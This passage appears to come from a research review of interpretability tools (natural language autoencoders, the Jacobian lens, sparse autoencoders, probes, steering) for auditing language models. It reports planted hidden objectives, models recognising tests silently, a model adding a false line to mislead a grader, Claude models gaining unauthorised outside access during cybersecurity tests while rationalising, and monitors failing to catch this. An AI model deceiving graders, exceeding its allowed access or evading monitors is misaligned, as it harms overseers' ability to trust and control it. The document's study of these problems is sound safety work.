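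Auditors have to sample instead, and can easily miss a brief signal. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 tokens in a response have activations that reveal a hidden aim. The chance that 50 randomly chosen tokens include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 20/5,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

Researchers using NLAs also have to choose the right layer. In a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive, an NLA reading just before the middle layer produced descriptions that included the motive. Descriptions from NLAs reading two thirds of the way through the model included some of the resulting habits but not the motive.

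### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is less expressive than an NLA but far cheaper to run. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word at some point in the future, as Anthropic explains. To find these patterns, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a tiny change in an activation would alter the model's last layer, from which it chooses its words. Write h(ℓ, t) for the running total at layer ℓ and token t. The lens for that layer is

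J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where t′ is the same token or a later one, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is one table of numbers, or matrix, per layer. To read an activation h, researchers calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm rescales the list, W (the model's own final step) gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

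The averaging removes effects specific to one context. An activation representing Paris might push the model towards "France" in one sentence and "expensive" in another. Averaging across many sentences leaves mostly a tendency to mention Paris.

In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy out a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither word appeared in the text. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies the model's final step directly to the activation. It works well in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier ones, where the model represents things differently.

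The R-lens, a later version of the J-lens, changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network so that fewer errors build up. When a prompt asks for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the new lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2 instead of layer 14, according to *R-lens*. The smallest models tested showed no benefit, and the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showed the most. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further version, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present this as preliminary.

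Outside researchers have had mixed results. Anthropic's invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include an independent replication of some findings on an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda concludes that the method is clearly finding something significant, whether or not it resembles a workspace in the brain. But *J-Lens* reports that the logit lens outperformed the method at all 11 layers tested in the smallest version of GPT-2, an old model, and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. The R-lens also brought no improvement on the smallest models, so these methods may work better on large models, which matter more for safety.

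The words in the lens account for a small part of what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space and find that it makes up at most 10% of the variance in activations. But variance is a poor guide to importance. They split the representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then asked Claude to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped in a different item using only one of the two parts. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. An NLA that explains 61% of the variance could therefore capture most of what matters or very little of it.

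A model can also use information that never reaches the J-space. When Claude continued a story in the past tense, it chose suitable words, but "past" did not appear in the lens until the researchers asked when the events took place. With its J-space suppressed, Claude could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. An auditor using the lens might therefore find a plan that the model has to work out step by step but miss a harmful habit that the model carries out automatically.

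In its basic version, the lens also has no separate entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, although the R-lens shows that those layers contain at least some content the lens misses.

*Anthropic's J-Lens* measured a monitor's overhead on a small model and found it close to zero while the model writes, provided the monitor tracks only a few words. In Gemma-3-4B, tracking 100 words takes 100 × 2,560 multiplications per layer, or about 8.7 million over all 34 layers, while the model itself needs roughly 4 billion to process a token. But developers who limit the monitor this way have to guess in advance which words will matter.

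### Letting AI write and test the explanations

Large dictionaries are useful only if their features have labels. Labeling the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take one person nearly 300 working years at one minute each. Automated interpretability uses other AI models to do the labeling. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system in which language models write and score an explanation of each feature. A typical system shows one model texts that activate a feature and asks what they have in common, then tests the explanation much as Goodfire's agents and judge model did for single neurons.

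Researchers are also trying to automate the reading of attribution graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents a system that runs a model on a series of prompts about chosen concepts and groups the features that respond in similar ways. People only have to check the list of concepts. So far the system has handled short factual prompts on a small model, and its developers have not yet tested the groups by intervening on the model.

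AI can label features faster, but the evidence behind the labels may still be misleading. While studying addition, Anthropic's researchers labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" after looking at texts that activated it. The feature actually detected one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, which in those texts was always followed by a sum ending in 5. An AI labeller given the same examples could easily make the same mistake. The researchers could discover it only because they could run the model on every addition problem in the range, but nobody can list every situation in which a model might refuse a request, let alone deceive someone.

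Small error rates also add up when an explanation involves many features. If each label has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all the labels in a 20-feature circuit are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Intervening on the original model can catch some of these errors, as it did in the Dallas example. Automated systems therefore need to run causal tests as well as write descriptions. More computing power allows more of these tests, but they can't cover a situation that neither the people nor the agents thought to include.

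### Reading a sample and reading everything

Some interpretability methods can be run on frontier models despite their size. Anthropic has run NLAs on Opus 4.6 and the J-lens on Opus 4.5, both among the most capable models of their time. It is already practical for a developer to examine a few answers closely and to check whole transcripts for some warning signs.

An obvious way to combine the methods is to run the J-lens on every token and use NLAs or attribution graphs wherever it flags something. Suppose the lens flags 60% of the passages that matter, and closer study correctly identifies 80% of those. Together, the methods find 48% of the passages that matter (0.6 × 0.8). Better NLAs could raise this to at most 60%, because nobody looks closely at passages the lens didn't flag.

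The third premise therefore looks fairly strong for a developer who wants interpretability as an extra layer of protection, but much weaker for one who needs to rule out hidden goals. No current method provides a reliable estimate of how much it misses, whether researchers count features or measure variance.

### When the architecture changes

Developers have to rebuild these tools for each new model, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, without studying it closely, that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model with different later training. A new architecture takes more work. To use the R-lens on mixture-of-experts models, its developers had to write extra rules for the experts and hold the router's choices fixed. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the running total is a matrix instead of a list, which required another change. These changes were fairly small, and the lens showed its largest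 advantage on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but they take time, which may be short before a release.

Reasoning in hidden states would be a bigger change. An ordinary model can already do more reasoning in a single pass through its layers before it writes a word, and all three methods still apply to it. Developers could also build a model that feeds its activations back into itself and makes many passes before writing anything. With 100 passes per word, an attribution graph would have 100 times as many layers to trace, and its predictions are already poor across many layers. The J-lens would have to carry its derivatives back through every pass, so errors could build up further. A single average per layer might also mix early and late stages of the reasoning, so researchers would probably need a separate matrix for each stage.

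NLAs should carry over most easily, because a verbalizer needs only one activation at a time. But researchers prepare NLAs with summaries of the text the model has read, and check the NLAs' descriptions against that text. Hidden passes produce no text to summarise or check against, so researchers would have to rely more on interventions, like the one with odd and even numbers.

The J-lens and NLAs also work only if a model's intermediate results take a form close to words. Today's models have to produce a token after every pass, which may encourage that form. Any such pressure would be weaker in a model that could run 100 passes without writing a token. The human brain is a partial counterexample, since its signals loop constantly and people can still put many of their thoughts into words.

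## What reading internals has found in safety tests and investigations

Developers have now used interpretability on frontier models enough to judge what it has contributed. A discovery made by reading a model's internals justifies relying on these tools only if simpler methods would have missed it. The cleanest test is to have auditors examine the same model with and without a white-box tool and compare how often they succeed. Researchers can run this test only when they know the right answer, which usually means planting the flaw themselves. When a flaw arises in ordinary training, they have to make a rougher judgment about whether someone could have found it by talking to the model, reading its reasoning or searching its training data.

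### Anthropic's auditing game

A team at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motive and challenged four other teams to find it (Marks, Treutlein et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). This version did whatever it believed would earn a high score from a reward model, which developers use to grade a language model's answers during training.

The team first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and penalising advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An auditor could easily notice chocolate in the model's recipes, but to win, an auditing team had to find the objective that connected the odd behaviours.

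*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Amodei wrote at the time that some teams had made good use of interpretability, but a contest between four teams is too small to show how much difference it made. Anthropic later explained that interpretability tools had worked in this game by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. This is a legitimate method, because developers have their own training data, but it would fail if the relevant data were extremely rare or if no particular data were responsible.

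People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced them with AI agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. The successful autoencoder may have mainly been an elaborate way to search for those documents.

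### The same game with natural language autoencoders

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether internals could reveal the motive without the incriminating data. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the flawed model and use different combinations of tools.

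According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data found the motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. This is the clearest case so far of a white-box tool helping an auditor find something that an otherwise identical auditor missed.

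A success rate of 12–15% is more useful than it sounds, because agents can try again. If each run had a 13% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded would be

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

compared with at most 26% at the lower rate. But the developer would then have ten reports, of which only one or two were likely to be right, and would have to work out which.

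How much the NLA helped depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search all of it, the NLA still improved their results. When they could search only the data from the first stage, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA brought no benefit. NLAs mostly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause, and did not help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

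Two of the researchers' choices may have favoured the NLA. They applied it at a layer where earlier work had already located the motive, whereas someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. They also changed the grading rules after deciding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from internals. The change may well have been right, and they checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, but they had also developed the method being graded.

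### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing tools on a single model with a single motive can't establish which ones work in general. AuditBench has 56 models, which cover 14 behaviours, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained each model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

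An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best black-box tool, which used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%, and every white-box tool did worse than all three.

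The average effect of the five white-box tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models.

| Source of the planted behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Milder | About zero |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 percentage points |

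White-box tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. Extra information can distract an agent and make it less successful. For example, one tool steered the target model towards honesty, but the steered model often reported faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%. On the hardest models, where researchers had combined example conversations with the stronger training, no tool, white-box or black-box, raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

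How useful an interpretability tool appears depends on what it is compared with. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools, and in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

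Some of the white-box tools' poor results came from how the agent used them. When it investigated a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable auditor might have used the evidence better. AuditBench appeared three months before Anthropic published its NLA work, so the comparison leaves out the white-box tool that did best in the other game.

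Many of the planted behaviours appear in a model's outputs, which favours black-box tools. Interpretability can help more when outputs reveal little. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify deliberately underperforming models.

### Sparse autoencoders against probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team came to doubt them. The team spent the first half of 2024 trying to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations better, but Nanda did not learn much from this. The team then tried using them for practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders did worse than probes and steering when researchers already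 knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but did well when researchers wanted ideas about why a model was behaving as it did.

Probes have an advantage in detection because researchers train them on labelled examples of what they want to find. For an activation x, a probe calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

where w and b come from training on the labels, and σ turns the result into a probability. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. Suppose its dictionary has features for requests about weapons, fraud and hacking, but none for stalking. A detector built from these features would miss the stalking requests, whereas a probe trained on examples of all four could learn to recognise them.

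Comparisons from 2026 mostly confirm DeepMind's result. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit for any group of models in AuditBench, and they did not reliably help agents in the game with the Oxford documents. According to *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the field, dictionaries of features generally failed to outperform simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Many features were also vaguer than their labels. For example, one labelled "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring text.

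AuditBench also casts some doubt on the use of sparse autoencoders that Nanda still favours. The agents did not know what they were looking for, so a source of new ideas should have helped, but they gained little from the autoencoders. The programming example suggests one explanation, that the agents couldn't turn good clues into a hypothesis.

These results are evidence against sparse autoencoders more than against interpretability, since probes also read activations. But researchers have to know what they are looking for before they can train a probe, so probes are a poor way to discover unexpected goals. A probe that beats a sparse autoencoder may also do no better than a language model that only reads the conversation, and developers need that comparison to judge whether black-box methods will suffice.

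### Removing Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of tests

Steering has been more useful in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's misalignment tests, according to Nanda. It was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. The result could mean that Claude was safe, or that it behaved well because it suspected a test.

To separate these explanations, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test with those on a prompt saying that it was talking to a real user. The difference gave them a direction for suspicion,

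v = h(test) − h(real user)

They then ran the misalignment tests again while subtracting a multiple of this direction from the model's activations:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. If Claude behaved well only because it suspected a test, it should have misbehaved more often once the suspicion was gone. By Nanda's account, the model did seem to stop thinking that it was in a test, so Anthropic could go back to using its tests. Nanda gives no figures for how often the steered model misbehaved, which leaves open how much of Claude's good behaviour had depended on suspicion.

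Black-box testers can address the same problem by making their tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. NLA readings showed the same or less suspicion in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. Steering has the advantage that researchers can vary the model's suspicion by degrees without changing the test.

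But subtracting a direction can change more than suspicion. For example, it might make the model more careless in general. Researchers can check this by steering with a random direction of the same size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 0% of tests normally, 8% when they subtract the suspicion direction, and 7% when they subtract a random one. Nearly all of the increase would then come from disturbing the model rather than from removing its suspicion.

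Nanda's strategic lesson from this work is that a subtraction involving a single pair of prompts worked, while researchers' long pursuit of a near-complete understanding of networks didn't help with this problem. The result supports pragmatic interpretability, and it came from changing the model's internals without first explaining them.

### Suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6 did not mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but had not said so. They ran 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For each response, they picked 50 tokens at random, had the NLA describe the activations there, and counted the response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. For comparison, they checked what the model wrote.

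The readings showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic reported a rate of 16% in an evaluation of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. In ordinary use of Claude's website, the rate was below 1%. The readings add information that one black-box method, reading what the model writes, can miss, so developers can't take the model not mentioning a test as evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

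Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly check what the model believed, so they checked whether the readings moved in the right direction. They made the prompts more realistic and, on six evaluations, also steered the model towards or away from suspicion. The readings rose and fell as expected in all six, even where the model's text never mentioned a test.

The percentages are harder to interpret. The graders counted a description as showing awareness if it said the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench tasks. A model could recognise that format without behaving differently, so a reading of 26% does not mean that suspicion changed the model's behaviour a quarter of the time.

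In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA also detected suspicion less often than Claude mentioned it in writing. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long, and the NLA found no sign of suspicion even in the tokens next to where Claude had written about it.

The obvious black-box alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this might work too, but object that the model might form the suspicion only when asked, and that a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons to prefer readings from the time of the response, but without trying the question, nobody can say how much more the NLA revealed than asking would have.

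### Tracing odd behaviour before release

NLAs also helped Anthropic explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was a native speaker of that language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian at points in the prompt before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

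This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They looked for such examples and found them. Searching the training data for English prompts with foreign answers would have found the same fault without the NLA, but the researchers got the idea for that search from the NLA.

In another case, automated black-box tests showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, Claude relied on an answer it had worked out in advance. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave its answer, which the researchers took to mean that it had noticed the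 discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph confirmed that Claude had calculated the answer in advance but did not settle whether it had meant to deceive, so the conclusion that it had not planned to deceive rests on the NLA.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview produced a more worrying example. During training, the model was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and described the false line as a way to mislead it, though the model had written nothing about this. Anyone who compared the program with the instruction could have seen that the line was false, but the NLA added evidence about the motive, which matters because a developer would fix carelessness and cheating in different ways.

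### Explaining the incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models often wrote that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic reported in July that they seemed to believe it. In the September assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

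In the case that concerned Anthropic most, investigators used both kinds of method to find out whether Claude Mythos 5 had really believed it was in a simulation.

| Method | What investigators did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident the model clearly recognised such evidence at about 1% of its actions |
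| Black-box | Added stronger evidence that the systems were real | At one point, the share of runs in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions barely changed |
| Black-box | Told the model that its operators would not read its answer | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |
| White-box | Compared activations with those that usually come before words such as "perhaps" | Signs of doubt appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in a comparison set |
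| White-box | Ran an NLA at 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated | At 44 of them (19%), descriptions indicated that it was real |

The black-box differences are much larger. Going by the comparison set, about 71% (8.2 ÷ 11.6) of the signs of doubt would have appeared anyway. The 19% is more striking but harder to judge. That would require running the same NLA on a genuine simulation to see how often it wrongly indicated that the systems were real.

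Investigators also looked for signs that the models were rationalising, or making up reasons for what they were going to do anyway. Using NLAs, they found stable signs of this in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.

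Investigators tried to rule this out for a second, unreleased model by comparing two groups of its answers. In 210 answers, the model said it would not act against real targets but carried on with its task, and investigators found signs of rationalisation in 10 of them. They found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But if this second group included only the 15 or so answers in which the model did not carry on, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signs in it even if they were equally common in both groups.

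Anthropic calls the white-box results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own. It puts the most trust in the model's visible reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

Anthropic also learned more from black-box experiments about why the model had kept going. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the last thing in its context was a reminder to stay within the task, but it stopped 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Its own recent activity seems to have kept it going. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced this kind of biased reasoning.

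AISI investigated a separate incident from July, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated replications of the test and direct questions, and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. These methods were enough to reach much the same conclusion that Anthropic had reached about the earlier incidents.

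Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's visible reasoning after a run. It found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. This suggests a use for white-box monitors, which read activations and so would not have to rely on the model's own account. Anthropic also found that its live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and that its filters for cybersecurity misuse would have blocked the incident.

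### Sorting the results by how the flaw came to light

| Kind of result | What white-box methods added |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | A clear gain in the game with the Oxford documents when agents had no training data, but lower success rates than the best black-box tools in AuditBench |
| Naturally arising flaws found before release | Evidence of unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6, a way to test Sonnet 4.5 with less suspicion, and likely causes for behaviour that outputs had already revealed |
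| Explanations found after the event | Weak support for conclusions that black-box experiments had established more firmly |

Planted flaws allow the fairest comparisons, but developers deciding whether to release a model need to find flaws that nobody planted. In pre-release audits, white-box methods have helped most by exposing a weakness in the tests themselves. None of these cases involved a dangerous goal that black-box tests had missed, and nobody repeated the audits without white-box tools to see what they would have missed. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incident revealed, although the company says all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence.

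## What a clean or an alarming reading would prove

A developer that depends on interpretability would use a reading of a model's internals to justify one of two decisions. If the reading is clean, the developer releases the model and has to trust that the tools missed nothing important. If the reading is alarming, the developer has to fix the model or hold it back, which is expensive if the alarm is false. The evidence can support the second decision better than the first, but developers have more reason to avoid the second.

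### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

An alarming reading gives researchers something to check. If a feature linked to cheating is active while a model edits its own tests, they can suppress the feature, see whether the behaviour changes, and look for prompts that make the model cheat openly. A clean reading gives them no such lead, because it looks the same whether the model is sound or the tools missed a flaw.

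In May 2025 Neel Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Nanda had earlier accepted the usual argument that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear but would struggle to fake its own computation. Nanda now thought this argument held black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools introduce errors and leave out mechanisms. Researchers also have no ground truth to check their explanations against, so they rely on proxies and can't tell how much they have understood. A model seems to contain many special cases and partly learned heuristics as well as clean structure. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean structure but couldn't be sure, and nobody knows whether proving its absence would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

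One proposed way around this is to run only the parts of a model that people understand. If researchers could explain 99.9% of a model, they could build a copy from the explained parts and leave out any hidden goal in the rest. Nanda doubts that this would be safe, because the exact strengths of the features could carry information nobody has noticed, and parts that make sense individually may do something unexpected together. The copies built so far also lose far too much of the original's ability.

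Nanda predicts, without much confidence, that interpretability won't be highly reliable in systems far more capable than people, where high reliability tentatively means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Large numbers of AIs doing research might find something that people have not. Black-box methods don't reach that standard either, because models can recognise tests and feign obedience. But testers can strengthen these methods, for example by editing a model's reasoning so that it seems to have decided it isn't being tested, or by asking many copies the same question and looking for inconsistencies. Anthropic did something close to the latter when it showed evidence from the Mythos 5 incident to separate copies of the model.

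The research organisation FAR.AI puts more weight on the weaknesses of black-box monitoring. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes those weaknesses as structural and white-box methods as more promising. The decline of visible reasoning supports that comparison, but it does not make a clean reading more trustworthy. FAR.AI could therefore be right that white-box methods are more promising, and Nanda could still be right that neither approach leads to high reliability.

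### One scan and a thousand models

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, and a scan catches 90% of the flawed models but falsely flags 5% of the sound ones. On average, the scan would produce these results:

| Result of the scan | Flawed models | Sound models | Chance that a model with this result is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Clean | 5 | 902.5 | 0.6% |

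Write p for the share of models that are flawed, s for the share of flaws the scan catches and f for the share of sound models that set off a false alarm. The chance of a flaw after a clean scan is

P(flaw | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With these numbers, a clean scan cuts the estimated risk from 5% to about 0.6%. An alarm is right only about half the time because sound models far outnumber unsound ones, and some of them trigger false alarms.

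If the scan catches only 50% of the flaws that arise in ordinary training, it misses 25 flawed models instead of 5, and the risk after a clean scan is 25 / 927.5, or about 2.7%. A developer who believed the 90% figure would underestimate that risk almost fivefold. The same mistake affects alarms much less, since they are still right about 34% of the time. How much reassurance a clean scan gives therefore depends on the scan's miss rate, which is the number researchers find hardest to measure.

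*Calibrating alignment evals* makes a similar point about pass rates, which mean little unless we know what share of flawed models the test catches. Suppose 97 of 100 models pass a test that never raises false alarms. If the test catches only 60% of flawed models, the three failures imply that about five models are flawed and two of them passed. If it catches 99%, the same result implies that almost no flawed models passed.

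A developer releases one model, not a thousand, so the 5% is the developer's estimate, before scanning, of the chance that the model has a flaw. Someone who starts at 1% ends at about 0.1% after a clean scan, and someone who starts at 50% ends at about 9.5%. They can agree on how accurate the scan is and still disagree about releasing the model. Getting from 5% to below 0.1% would take a scan that catches about 98% of flaws.

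### Why planted flaws don't settle the catch rate

Researchers can measure a scan's catch rate only if they know which flaws it missed, and they usually know this only because they planted the flaws. A tool that finds 45 of 50 planted flaws has a catch rate of about 90% for flaws planted that way. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped with some groups of models and hurt with others, depending on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviours. If the method of planting matters that much, there is no reason to expect the same catch rate for flaws that nobody planted.

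Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, the deliberate kind that most worries safety researchers. Much apparent deception may be simpler. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe, but a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned only that whining works. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice seems closer to the dog's learned habit than to a bluff.

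A harder case is a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries don't show which.

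Role-play causes similar confusion. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the president asks whether everything there is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said it was, but surrounded the answer with a description of its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. MASK's scoring would count this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher or AI engineer.

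A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, it usually kept to this under questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect, so its claim in the first case may have been an honest mistake.

A deception detector could score 90% on a mixed set of test cases by recognising role-play or trained reflexes rather than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published probes on role-play in which characters state falsehoods, and reports failures. Developers present some of the probes as deception detectors but had in effect trained them to detect lies. More varied training facts do not seem to solve the problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the subject and structure of those facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in probe performance, and the paper favours detectors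 aimed at particular kinds of deception.

Researchers have tried to get better labels. They can label a model deceptive when its visible reasoning admits to deception, but this mislabels as honest any deception the reasoning doesn't mention, which is the kind developers most need white-box tools to detect. They can also train a model on documents that state a falsehood, so that they know what it believes, but the model doesn't always adopt the belief, especially if it is implausible. *Did you lie?* (2026) verifies models' beliefs before testing detectors on them. Verification is harder if the model has also learned to hide the belief, because asking the model no longer works.

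Agents carrying out tasks may provide better examples of deception, since their actions can contradict their words. If an agent tampers with a test and then reports success, people can check what it did. But Smith and colleagues point out that such behaviour may still be a reflex that training rewarded. They don't claim that deception detectors fail. A detector trained on simple lies might generalise perfectly well, but nobody could currently demonstrate that it does.

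### What deception would be in a list of numbers

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) distinguishes intentional descriptions of a model, which cover what it believes and intends, from algorithmic ones, which cover numbers such as its activations. Calling a model deceptive is an intentional description. Angelou and Smith argue that researchers have mostly improved algorithmic descriptions without working out how they relate to intentional ones, and that a deception detector would need both.

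A reading is easiest to interpret when one internal variable corresponds to one intentional state. Refusal may work this way, because some models have a direction in their activations that reliably makes them decline a request. A researcher could read from that direction that the model has decided to refuse. Other states might consist of several simpler ones, or the network might represent the same state in several overlapping ways.

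In the worst case, no part of the network corresponds to the state at all. A chess program finds that one move is better than another by searching through possible moves, but it has no variable for that knowledge, which comes from the search as a whole. Angelou and Smith use the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor who has seen all the parts of a university and still expects to find the university among them. Someone looking for the deception circuit could be making the same mistake.

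One proposal is to break strategic deception into the abilities it requires, so that researchers can look for each one separately. A strategic deceiver needs a model of the world, of itself and of the person it is deceiving. It also needs to be able to pursue a goal over time and probably to hide its reasoning. But honest tasks can require these abilities too, as a good tutor needs a model of the student. Finding them in a network would therefore show that it could deceive people, without showing that it does.

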